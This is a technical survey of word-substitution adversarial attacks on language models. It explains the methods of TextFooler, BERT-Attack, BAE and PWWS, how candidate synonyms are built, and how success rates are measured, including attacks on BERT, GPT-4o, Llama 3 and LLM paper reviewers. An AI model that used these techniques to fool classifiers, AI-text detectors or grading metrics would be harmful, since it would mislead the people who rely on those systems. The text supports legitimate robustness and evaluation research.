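# Word and Token Substitution Attacks on Language Models, and Their Use to Test Evaluation Metrics

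## What a discrete text attack is and the parts it is made of

A discrete text attack is a method for making a language model err by replacing a few words, or pieces of words, in its input. The attacker usually starts from a text that the model handles correctly and looks for a close variant that people would read the same way but that changes the model's output. Some attacks instead make an edit that changes the correct output but not the model's output. Researchers use both kinds to find weaknesses in classifiers, produce extra training data, and test programs that grade text. The attacked model is called the victim model, and an edited text that makes it err is called an adversarial example.

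The term "adversarial example" comes from image recognition. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced it for pictures with a change too small to see that altered a network's prediction. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple account of how this can happen. Suppose a unit in a network multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by a tiny amount ε, and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount, the sum rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. Because a picture has many pixels, n is large, and changes too small to see can add up to a large effect. In one of their demonstrations, ε matched the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

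Text cannot be changed in such small steps. A word can only be exchanged for another word, and any reader who compares the two versions will see the exchange. A single exchange can also reverse the meaning. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie", where a sentiment classifier that changes its answer has made no mistake. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different strings of text are never indistinguishable, so the definition used for images does not carry over. For text, it instead requires that the edit fool the model and satisfy a stated set of linguistic conditions. In most attacks, those conditions are a proxy for the property that matters, that the edit is label-preserving, meaning the correct output does not change.

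### Tokens, word vectors and gradients

A language model computes with numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens and looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), which describes an early attack on a film-review classifier, used a dictionary of 10,000 words, each with an integer key, plus one shared entry for everything else. Later models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, split rarer words into pieces, so a token may be only part of a word. Attack code that ignores the difference between tokens and words can produce non-words, such as "aren'too" from "aren't".

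The model then maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers learned in training (128 in the film-review classifier). Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of how closely two directions match is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. A sentence encoder produces one vector for a whole sentence, so the same formula can be used to compare two sentences.

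The gradient measures, for each number in the input, how fast the model's error would grow if that number rose slightly. An attacker can alter an image by adding a small multiple of the gradient's signs to the pixels. A word vector changed this way almost always matches no word, so Papernot and colleagues searched their dictionary for the word whose vector's difference from the current one best matched the signs of the gradient.

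### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send in texts and read the output scores, such as "negative, 78%". In a hard-label attack, the model returns only its top answer. (Many papers call both of the last two settings black-box, and distinguish them as soft-label or score-based and hard-label or decision-based.) Scores help the attacker because they show progress before the label changes. An edit that lowers the model's confidence from 78% to 60% is worth keeping, but an attacker who sees only the label can't tell that it helped. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that hard-label access is the more realistic assumption, since most commercial interfaces do not return confidence scores.

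An attacker can also build the edited texts against substitute models and send only the most promising ones to the victim. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with four substitutes. With ten queries per text, it changed BERT's label on 93.0% of the Yelp reviews that BERT had classified correctly. TextFooler, a well-known attack that depends on scores, changed the label on 14.8% with a hundred queries. Keeping a model's internals secret is therefore weak protection when similar models are easy to obtain.

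### Four interchangeable parts

By 2020 there were dozens of attacks, most of them in separate code and with separate ideas of what counted as success. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, released a Python framework that rebuilt 16 of them from a common stock of parts. An attack in this scheme has four:

- The goal function scores an edited text by the victim's output and decides whether the attack has succeeded. For a classifier the goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted one). For a translation system it may be a translation that shares no words with the original output.
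- The transformation takes a text and returns a list of edited versions, for example every version with one word exchanged for a synonym.
- A constraint looks at an edited version and answers yes or no. Common constraints demand that the new word be the same part of speech, or that a sentence encoder place the two texts close together.
- The search method decides which edited versions to try and in what order. It stops when the goal function reports success or when there is nothing left to try.

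Researchers can combine these parts in any way, so they can turn an attack on classifiers into an attack on translation systems by replacing the goal function and keeping the transformation, constraints and search method. They can also turn it into a test of an evaluation metric by using a goal function that is met when the metric's score changes by more than a set amount.

A weakness of this division of labour is that the goal function is computed only from the victim model's output. Whether that output is wrong depends on whether the edit preserved the label. Only the transformation and the constraints address this, and both are automatic approximations.

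### The formal statement

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, state the problem for word substitution in a form that covers most of the literature. Let the original text be x = w₁w₂…wₙ. For each position i there is a candidate set Bᵢ, the replacements that the attacker may use there. A candidate set may be empty. The attacker chooses at most one member of each set, and where the attacker chooses none, the original word stays. The texts within reach are therefore

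S(x) = { w₁′w₂′…wₙ′ : wᵢ′ ∈ Bᵢ ∪ {wᵢ} for every i }.

Now let F be the victim model, G the goal function and C₁, …, Cₘ the constraints. An edited text x′ in S(x) is a successful adversarial example when

G(F, x′) is true, and Cⱼ(x, x′) is true for every j from 1 to m.

For an untargeted attack on a classifier, G(F, x′) is true when F(x′) ≠ y, where y is the correct label of the original text.

Some constraints apply to a single word, such as a minimum similarity between the old word and the new. An attacker can apply these in advance by leaving words that violate them out of Bᵢ. Others apply to the whole text, such as a cap on the number of changed words. The attacker can check these only on a particular combination of substitutions. Even ten words with four candidates each allow 5¹⁰ − 1, or nearly ten million, edited texts.

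Defenders also use the set S(x). *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on certified defenses, defines a classifier as robust on x if F(x′) = F(x) = y for every x′ in S(x). Meeting this definition is much harder than surviving one attack, because a search method tries only a small part of S(x). However, this definition covers only the words in the candidate sets.

### One word, worked through

Morris and colleagues open their paper on reevaluating such attacks with a sentence from a film review: "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." The victim model, a BERT model fine-tuned on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, correctly labels the sentence negative, but labels it positive when "film" is changed to "films".

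The goal function here is untargeted, so the attack succeeds if the model outputs any label other than negative. The transformation replaces a word with one of its neighbours in a set of word vectors. "Films" is a near neighbour of "film", so B₃ contains "films". This attack derives from TextFooler, which does not replace very common words such as "the" and "and", so B₂, B₄ and B₆ are empty.

"Films" passes three constraints that are either stricter than TextFooler's or new. The vectors of the old and new word must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, and the sentence encoder's vectors for the two whole sentences must reach 0.98. LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, must also find no new errors.

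The search method is greedy. It deletes each word in turn, records how far the victim model's confidence in "negative" falls, and ranks the words by that drop. It then works down the ranking, tries the permitted candidates at each position, keeps the one that lowers that confidence most, and stops as soon as the label changes. In this sentence, one replacement changes the label. The new label is wrong, because advice to skip several films is no more favourable than advice to skip one.

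### From typing errors to language models that grade

The earliest word-swap attacks did little to preserve meaning. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues made a classifier mislabel all 2,000 of its training reviews by changing about 9 words in reviews that averaged 71, but their method did not check that the new sentences made sense. Character edits can avoid this problem because readers easily correct typing errors. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news item, and a classifier that had labelled it world news with 57% confidence relabelled it science and technology with 95% confidence. When they replaced whole words under strict constraints, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences that the attacked model had classified correctly.

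*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) made synonym substitution much more effective. The attack took candidate words from word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together, and filtered them with a language model. It then searched with a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the best edited texts to make new ones. Edits such as "terrible" to "horrific" changed the model's label for 97% of film reviews. The attack succeeded 70% of the time on a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The attacked models were small networks by later standards.

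BERT became the standard target in 2019 and 2020. Jin and colleagues published TextFooler, and Li and colleagues followed with BERT-Attack, which used BERT to propose the replacements. In the TextAttack framework's introductory example, TextFooler changes "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor", and a BERT classifier's prediction changes from 99% positive to 100% negative. Tan and colleagues' Morpheus, also from 2020, made translations worse by replacing words with other inflections of the same word, such as "film" with "films".

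| Attack | Goal function | Transformation | Main constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, word version | Any wrong label | Swap chosen by gradient | Word similarity, part of speech, number of changes | Beam search (keeps several partial edits) |
| Alzantot and colleagues | Any wrong label | Neighbouring word vectors | Word distance, language-model score, share of words changed | Genetic algorithm |
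| TextFooler | Any wrong label | Neighbouring word vectors | Word distance, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, most important word first |
| BERT-Attack | Any wrong label | BERT's guesses for a hidden word | Sentence similarity, number of changes | Greedy, most important word first |
| Morpheus | Low translation score | Other inflections | None beyond the common rule | Greedy |

The usual rule is a ban on replacing very common words. The attacks in the table share many parts, and a new attack often combines one or two new parts with several old ones.

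Researchers have now used the same methods on larger models and on models that assign scores. Guo and colleagues used 50 queries per text and only the model's output labels to change a GPT-4o model's answers on 71.7% of short film reviews, altering about one word in five. *SEP-Attack* succeeded on 65.0% of Yelp reviews against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Neither is a current frontier model, so these percentages can't be used to predict results on the newest systems. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) used TextFooler and BERT-Attack to attack the scores that language models predict when they review scientific papers.

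### How researchers measure an attack

The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attacker finds a valid, successful edit. In most papers, the attacker targets only texts that the victim classified correctly before the attack, because a poor classifier's existing errors would otherwise inflate the rate.

After-attack accuracy is the share of texts that the victim still gets right after every successful edit replaces its original text. If the victim's original accuracy is A and the attack's success rate on the texts the victim got right is R, the after-attack accuracy is A(1 − R). In one of the TextAttack framework's experiments, TextFooler reduced a small sentiment classifier's accuracy from 77.30% to 2.23%, a success rate of about 97%.

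The perturbation rate is the share of words that the attacker changed, which is 10% for the "films" sentence. Papers often report it with other measures of quality, such as sentence similarity and the number of new grammatical errors. The query count is the number of times the attacker queried the victim. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) uses it as a stand-in for running time. It also matters to a real attacker, who may pay for each query and risks detection by sending many similar texts.

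These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the attack's search method and constraints. Morris and colleagues found that TextFooler's greedy search, under TextFooler's own constraints, succeeded against BERT on 91.1% of film-review sentences, with 18.9% of words changed and 77 queries on average. A genetic algorithm under the same constraints succeeded on 95.0% but needed 3,226 queries. Tightening the constraints to those of the "films" example, with the greedy search unchanged, cut success to 10.6%. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly, because a higher success rate may come from a better search or from looser rules about what counts as a valid edit.

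## Candidate words from word vectors and dictionaries

The simplest way for an attacker to find candidate replacements for a word is to look it up in a list, without considering the sentence around it. The attacker can build such a list once for a whole vocabulary and reuse it on every text, whereas a masked language model gives different candidates for the same word in different sentences. Most of these lists come from word vectors, the English dictionary database WordNet, or HowNet, a database that describes each meaning as a combination of smaller ones.

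### Word vectors and the problem of opposites

Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, and words with opposite meanings often occur in similar contexts. For example, people write about "expensive" and "inexpensive" restaurants in almost the same sentences, so the two words get almost the same vector. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) gives examples from GloVe, a widely used set of vectors. The five nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". The five nearest neighbours of "east" were other compass directions, starting with "west". An attacker who used these lists could turn a complaint about an expensive meal into praise for an inexpensive one, and a classifier would be right to change its answer.

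Counter-fitting is their remedy. It takes finished vectors and two lists of word pairs, one of synonyms and one of antonyms, and moves the vectors to reduce a cost with three terms. Write u for a word's original vector, u′ for its new one, and d(u, w) = 1 − cos(u, w) for the distance between two vectors. The terms are:

- Antonym repel: AR = Σ max(0, δ − d(u′, w′)), summed over all antonym pairs.
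- Synonym attract: SA = Σ max(0, d(u′, w′) − γ), summed over all synonym pairs.
- Vector space preservation: VSP = Σ max(0, d(u′, w′) − d(u, w)), summed over all pairs that were close neighbours in the original space.

The total cost is C = k₁AR + k₂SA + k₃VSP. Mrkšić and colleagues weighted the three terms equally and set δ to 1 and γ to 0. With these values, an antonym pair with a cosine similarity of 0.8 adds 0.8 to the cost, and adds nothing once the vectors are at right angles. A synonym pair with the same similarity adds 0.2, and adds nothing only when the vectors point the same way. The preservation term penalizes moving words apart if they started within a distance of 0.2 of each other. This keeps most of the information the vectors captured from text, including for words in neither list.

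The lists held 31,828 synonym pairs from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and 12,802 antonym pairs from PPDB and WordNet, for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. A full run took under two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards the neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford", and those of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly".

Mrkšić and colleagues also compared the vectors with human ratings of how similar two words are. Counter-fitting raised the rank correlation from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Paragram-SL999, a set of vectors that already drew on PPDB. An individual human rater reaches 0.78 on average. But similarity is a looser relation than an attacker needs. For example, counter-fitting corrected vectors that had placed "cat" and "lion" too far apart, yet "lion" is a poor replacement for "cat" in almost any sentence.

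The method also leaves many associated words close together, because it directly pushes apart only the pairs on the antonym list. The new neighbours of "British" included "London" and "BBC". "Bride" and "groom" remained too similar, as did "breakfast" and "dinner".

### The nearest-neighbour rule and its two settings

An attacker turns these vectors into a candidate set with two limits, a maximum number of neighbours N and a minimum cosine similarity θ:

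B(w) = { v : v is among the N nearest neighbours of w, and cos(v, w) ≥ θ }.

The stricter limit for a given word determines how many candidates it has. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports using N = 50 and θ = 0.7 with counter-fitted vectors.

The value of 0.7 does not match TextFooler's released code. Morris and colleagues give 0.5 for the same attack, and the version in TextAttack also uses 0.5. According to a comment in that version's source code, the paper gives 0.7, but the released code and some test results show 0.5. The value for reproducing TextFooler is therefore 0.5. This is a looser limit, which allows an angle of up to 60 degrees between the two vectors instead of 46.

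The published limit of 0.7 still causes confusion. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) describes lowering it to 0.5 as a change to the standard settings, although the released code already used 0.5. *Lost In Translation* (2023) also used 0.5, but with 40 neighbours, so two papers that report results for "TextFooler" may have used different candidate sets.

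Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, collected the settings of eight attacks. Four of them, including A2T, a 2021 attack by Yoo and Qi, can take their candidates from counter-fitted vectors:

| Attack | Maximum neighbours | Minimum cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | 8 | 0.75 |
| TextFooler, as released | 50 | 0.5 |
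| A2T | 20 | 0.8 |
| TextFooler as adjusted by Morris and colleagues | 50 | 0.9 |

Alzantot and colleagues limit the squared distance between word vectors to 0.5. Morris and colleagues show that for vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(u, v), so this limit is equivalent to a minimum cosine similarity of 0.75.

Chiang and Lee also took the words that TextFooler had replaced in a collection of news items and looked up the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of each in WordNet. On average, the 30 included 0.22 synonyms that matched the word's sense in the sentence, 1.01 synonyms of some other sense, and 1.55 other forms of the same word. There were no antonyms, which counter-fitting was designed to exclude. The remaining 27.22 words fell into none of these classes.

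Some of those 27 words may be good substitutes that WordNet does not list, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate them. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, showed crowd workers 100 of TextFooler's replacements in context and asked whether each preserved the meaning. On a scale of 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree", 24% scored above 5. Chiang and Lee found that fewer than 1% of the replacements TextFooler made in attacks on BERT were WordNet synonyms in the right sense. The dictionary test is evidently too strict, but most of the replacements failed the human test as well.

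### WordNet and the wrong sense

WordNet lists a separate set of synonyms for each sense of a word. PWWS, a 2019 attack by Ren and colleagues, pools the synonyms from all of a word's senses. Ren and colleagues set no similarity limit because they reasoned that a synonym needs no further check.

A synonym for one sense of a word is often wrong for another. Chiang and Lee give the example of a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for "recommend" in the sense "express a good opinion of", and "urge" and "advocate" in the sense "push for something". PWWS puts all three in the candidate set, even though a reviewer would not write "I highly urge it".

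Such errors make up most of the attack's output. Chiang and Lee used a program to assign a sense to each original word in 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT news classifier. Of the 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms of the sense in the text and 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense. A second count in the paper's appendix, with a separate class for other words, gives 16.2% and 73.2%. These shares are estimates because the program can misjudge a sense, but the individual cases are clear. In one news item, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos", and a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood was now said to have "analyzed his lineage". In another, "Wins Grant to Study Peptides" became "profits yield to bailiwick Peptides".

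The crowd workers' ratings show the same weakness in WordNet synonyms, many of which look reasonable until a reader sees which meaning the writer intended. When Hauser and colleagues showed word pairs without their sentences, the WordNet pairs from PWWS averaged 3.83 out of 7 and TextFooler's pairs averaged 3.88. In context, the averages fell to 2.70 for PWWS and 3.47 for TextFooler.

WordNet also has no synonyms for many words, including most names, so an attack that relies on it cannot replace those words.

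### HowNet and shared units of meaning

HowNet avoids most of these gaps because it describes words with sememes, which are meant to be the smallest units of meaning, instead of listing synonyms. Its compilers used about 2,000 sememes to describe more than 100,000 English and Chinese words. Each sense of a word has its own set of sememes.

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, built candidate sets by matching these descriptions. Let M(w) be the collection of sememe sets for a word w, with one set for each sense. A word v is a candidate for w when

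M(v) and M(w) have at least one sememe set in common, and v and w are the same part of speech.

The attack replaces only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. It looks up each word in its dictionary form, then restores the ending, so a plural noun gets a plural replacement.

This rule produces far more candidates than the alternatives. Zang and colleagues report the average number per word on three collections of text:

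| Source of candidates | IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film-review sentences | SNLI sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors, with the filters of Alzantot and colleagues | 3.44 | 3.27 | 3.42 |
| WordNet | 3.55 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| HowNet | 13.92 | 10.97 | 12.87 |

The word-vector figures reflect a limit of eight neighbours and a language-model filter. TextFooler's settings allow many more neighbours, so the table does not show that HowNet always gives the longest lists.

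Zang and colleagues argue that matching sememes excludes words that are related but not similar, which they say word vectors fail to do. How well this works depends on how finely the sememes describe a word, because the rule treats two words with different meanings as interchangeable if they have the same description. Like WordNet, the rule also has difficulty with ambiguous words, because it accepts two words if any sense of one matches any sense of the other.

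### Candidate lists compared

Zang and colleagues print the candidates from all three sources for "pie" in the SST-2 sentence "She breaks the pie dish and screams out that she is not handicapped." Because "pie" has one common meaning, the table also includes two lists from Chiang and Lee to show what happens with an ambiguous word. These are the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of "sets" in the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight", and WordNet's synonyms for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". A candidate counts as good here if substituting it preserves the sentence's meaning.

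| Word | Source | Good candidates | Bad candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| pie | Counter-fitted vectors, filtered | tart | pizza, apple, shoemaker, cake, cheesecake |
| pie | WordNet | none | none |
| pie | HowNet | none of the eight printed | cheese, popcorn, ham, cream, break, cake, pizza, chocolate (55 more not printed) |
| sets | Counter-fitted vectors | establishes, determines, set | stake, betting, gambling, toys, jeux, provides, identifies and 20 more |
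| recommend | WordNet | commend | urge, advocate |

"Shoemaker" is probably there because "cobbler" can mean either a fruit dessert or a person who mends shoes. A word has only one vector for all its meanings, so an ambiguous word can have neighbours that are unrelated to each other. The same thing happens with "sets", where half of the 30 neighbours concern games or gambling, and two of those are French words. Word vectors therefore have a wrong-sense problem too, although they have no list of senses that would show it.

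The HowNet candidates suggest that the description of "pie" records little more than that it is food. ("Break" may be a misprint for "bread".) Zang and colleagues nevertheless judged many of them appropriate. Whether a candidate set is good enough depends partly on the victim model's task. Their victim model classified sentiment, and replacing "pie" with "cheese" changes the sentence's meaning but not its sentiment label. If the victim were a metric that scores translations, the same substitution would introduce a real error, and a lower score would be correct.

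A list with some good candidates can still produce a bad edit, because the attack chooses the word that most helps it succeed. The neighbours of "team" included "squad" and "group", but also "equipment", "computer" and "remit". In the spaceflight story, TextFooler replaced "team" with "squad" further down but with "remit" in the headline, which then began "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline". Hauser and colleagues found that all four attacks they studied tended to favour replacements with low cosine similarity to the original word.

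### More candidates or better ones

Longer candidate lists make an attack more likely to succeed because they give the attacker more edited texts to try. Yoo and colleagues point out that a larger search space also means a looser definition of a valid adversarial example. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off for TextFooler, where a higher neighbour count or a lower similarity threshold gives more varied candidates but makes the edited sentences less similar to the original.

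Zang and colleagues loosened the limits on word distance and language-model score in the attack of Alzantot and colleagues, and measured how this affected the validity of the attacks. They asked people to label the sentiment of the edited SST-2 sentences, and counted an attack as valid if the human label still matched the original one.

| Victim model | Limits | Attack success rate | Valid share of successful attacks |
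|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM (a small recurrent network) | Original | 67.7% | 65.5% |
| BiLSTM | Loosened | 90.3% | 59.5% |
| BERT | Original | 66.2% | 74.5% |
| BERT | Loosened | 83.5% | 56.5% |

For BERT, multiplying the two percentages gives valid successes on 49% of the sentences before the change and 47% after it. The looser limits raised the raw success rate by 17 percentage points without producing more valid successes. For the BiLSTM, valid successes rose from 44% to 54% of the sentences, so the extra candidates exposed some additional weaknesses.

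In the same study, 70.5% of the HowNet attack's successes against the BiLSTM and 72.0% of those against BERT were valid. These rates did not differ significantly from those of the attacks that used WordNet or the original word-vector limits, so HowNet's longer candidate lists did not make the sentiment label measurably more likely to change. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the candidates, because the HowNet attack also used a different search method and changed fewer words in most of the tests.

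The opposite approach is to accept only closer neighbours. Morris and colleagues set a minimum similarity of 0.9, based on people's judgements of whether replacing one word in a pair with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. When they removed this minimum and kept their other constraints, the attack's success rate against BERT on Yelp reviews rose from 5.3% to 74.6%, a much larger effect than removing either the sentence encoder or the grammar checker.

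Hauser and colleagues argue that a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9 is too strict. In their ratings, people were more likely to accept replacements with higher similarity, which supports using a threshold, but they also accepted replacements well below 0.9. A threshold that high helps preserve meaning but also discards valid candidates.

No cosine similarity threshold would cleanly separate right-sense synonyms from wrong-sense synonyms or other forms of the same word. Chiang and Lee tested how well cosine similarity distinguishes right-sense synonyms from other words, on a scale where a perfect test scores 1 and a random one 0.5. It scored 0.980 against antonyms and at least 0.900 against random words, but only 0.627 against wrong-sense synonyms. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.433, worse than chance, because forms such as "votes" and "voted" usually have closer vectors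 than true synonyms do. Raising the threshold therefore removes synonyms before it removes inflections. The adjusted attack's outputs fit this pattern, with "Recall Vote" changed to "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed".

### Languages without such dictionaries

All three sources depend on human records of how words relate to each other. HowNet covers English and Chinese, and the WordNet that PWWS uses covers English. Counter-fitting can start from vectors for any language, but it needs lists of synonyms and antonyms in that language. The lists can include pairs for a particular task. Mrkšić and colleagues added pairs for restaurant searches that treated "Chinese" and "Indian" as antonyms, and a researcher could write similar pairs for a specialized field or a language with few resources.

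Another option is to use word relations from a language with better dictionaries. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) presents Attract-Repel, a successor to counter-fitting that also accepts pairs of words from two different languages. Relations recorded in one language can then shape the vectors of another. How Attract-Repel moves a pair also depends on where the pair lies relative to other words, which is not true of counter-fitting's attract and repel terms.

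Researchers can now also ask a language model to write the list. In *IndicDetect*, Devalla, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed synonyms in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil to test programs that detect AI-written text. They extracted frequent keywords from their texts and prompted a language model for substitutes. They also describe drawing on dictionaries with human-annotated synonym pairs. A language model can supply candidates for any language it handles well, but if it is given a word without a sentence, the list can still mix up the word's senses.

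There is little evidence on how often such lists fail outside English. Chiang and Lee studied only English attacks. They expect the same methods to produce the same faults in other languages, but say that confirming this needs human evaluation in each language.

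## Candidate words proposed by a masked language model

A masked language model is trained to predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. An attacker who takes candidates from such a model, rather than from a fixed list, can avoid many synonyms that fit a different sense of the original word. Most of these attacks use BERT or RoBERTa, a later model of the same type.

The attacker replaces a word with a mask token and runs the model on the text. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary (about 30,000 in the usual version of BERT), and the attacker keeps the most probable ones. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) illustrates the advantage over synonym lists with the sentence "The restaurant service was poor". A synonym list may suggest "broke" for "poor", whereas a masked language model can suggest "terrible", which fits the sentence and still criticizes the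 service.

A masked language model can also supply candidates for words that are missing from the lists. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, give the example of a news item about the US government's "cybersecurity chief". TextFooler could not replace "cybersecurity" because its vocabulary lacked the word, but the masked language model proposed "security", "surveillance", "cryptography", "intelligence" and "encryption".

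### Why a word that fits can change the meaning

A fluent replacement can reverse a sentence's sentiment. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's example, BERT may propose replacing "good" with "bad" in "the food was good". Both words are common in that position, and BERT is trained only to predict the hidden word. Word vectors have the same weakness before counter-fitting, but masking makes it worse because BERT can't see the original word. Other sentences in a long review may indicate that the food was good, but a four-word sentence has no such context.

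Opposites are the most obvious errors, but a fluent replacement can also change a fact. Li, Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a network built to deliver "live television" becomes one built to deliver "cable television". In another, a favourable restaurant review mentions that the server was new but "that did not impact our service at all". The attack changed "impact" to "enhance", and the victim model then labelled the review negative. The edited clause is less favourable than the original, so the model's new label may be partly justified. Such edits are a greater problem for the translation metrics that researchers later attacked with the same tools.

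Attackers therefore need a separate check on meaning. BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE, all from 2020, became the standard methods. They differ in whether they hide the original word, which kinds of edit they allow and how they check the result.

### BERT-Attack: predictions from the full sentence

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) runs BERT on the original text without masking any words and takes the K most probable tokens at each position as candidates. Li, Ma and colleagues give the example "I like the cat." If "cat" is masked, "dog" fits just as well. If "cat" stays in the input, BERT's predictions also depend on it, so they expect the candidates to be closer to it in meaning. This method also takes less computation, because a single run of BERT supplies candidates for every position, while masking requires a separate run for each word.

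BERT-Attack set K to 48, according to correspondence with an author quoted in TextAttack's source code. It discards very common words from the candidates. In sentiment tasks it also uses a dictionary to discard antonyms, because BERT does not distinguish them from synonyms. The standard version has no minimum probability for candidates. When Li, Ma and colleagues added one in a test on IMDB film reviews, the average number of queries fell only from 454 to 440, and the victim's after-attack accuracy rose from 11.4% to 12.4%.

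According to the quoted correspondence, Li, Ma and colleagues first generated all the adversarial examples and then removed those with low sentence-encoder similarity scores. They set the minimum score between 0.4 and 0.7 for datasets such as IMDB. For datasets such as MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, they set it between 0 and 0.2, which excludes very little. TextAttack instead applies a minimum of 0.2 to every dataset during the attack.

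On IMDB, BERT-Attack reduced the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT classifier from 90.9% to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words. TextFooler reduced it to 13.6%, but changed 6.1% of the words and needed two and a half times as many queries. In one successful edit, "i highly recommend it" became "i inordinately recommend it". The new wording is odd but still favourable, so the classifier's new label, negative, was wrong. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some other candidates are antonyms of the original word or unrelated to it.

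### Words made of several pieces

When a word consists of several pieces, BERT makes a separate prediction for each one. To replace a word of t pieces, BERT-Attack combines the K predictions for each piece in every possible way, which gives Kᵗ combinations. This number grows quickly:

| Pieces in the word | Combinations with K = 48 | Combinations with K = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 8 |
| 2 | 2,304 | 64 |
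| 3 | 110,592 | 512 |
| 4 | 5,308,416 | 4,096 |

Most combinations are not words. BERT-Attack ranks them by perplexity, which is lower for sequences that a language model rates as more probable, and keeps the best K. If p₁, …, pₜ are the probabilities of the pieces, the perplexity is

exp( −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₜ) / t ).

Two pieces with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, for example, have a perplexity of 10.

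Software that implements the attack has to limit this list or run slowly. OpenAttack, another open-source toolkit, keeps the four best predictions for each piece and scores only the first 24 combinations. A three-piece word has 4³ = 64 combinations, and because the code varies the last piece fastest, the first 24 never include the third or fourth prediction for the first piece. OpenAttack also scores the pieces without the surrounding sentence, so this step ignores the context that was the reason for using BERT.

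TextAttack's *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM* lists every combination of word pieces and scores each one using the predictions for the whole sentence. One version of this code sorts the combinations by perplexity but does not save the sorted list, so it keeps the first K in the original order instead of the best K. For a two-piece word, most of the combinations it keeps begin with the same piece. TextAttack's documentation now gives a default of 8 candidates instead of 48, to keep the running time manageable.

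These shortcuts remove only part of the attack's strength. When Li, Ma and colleagues skipped all words made of several pieces, BERT's after-attack accuracy rose from 5.1% to 7.1% on Yelp reviews and from 11.9% to 14.7% on MNLI. Including those words raised the time per IMDB review only from 14.2 to 16.0 seconds, so their own code probably limited the list of combinations too. In *Fraud's Bargain Attack*, Ni, Sun and Liu (2023) measured about 1,008 seconds per IMDB review for BERT-Attack. They used different hardware and a different victim model, but an unlimited list of combinations could explain much of the gap.

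### BAE: a gap in place of the word, or beside it

BAE masks the word before running BERT. It can also keep the word and add a mask to its left or right, so that BERT proposes a word to insert. A dictionary can't propose insertions, because there is no original word to look up.

For each gap, BAE takes BERT's 50 most probable tokens and removes those that score below 0.8 on a sentence-encoder similarity check. A replacement must also be the same part of speech as the original word. If any remaining candidate changes the victim's label, BAE uses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. If none does, it uses the one that most lowers the victim's confidence in the correct label, then moves on to the next word. BERT's later predictions are based on the edited text, so the candidates at one position can depend on earlier edits. The formal set S(x), which fixes the candidates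 for each position, does not describe such an attack.

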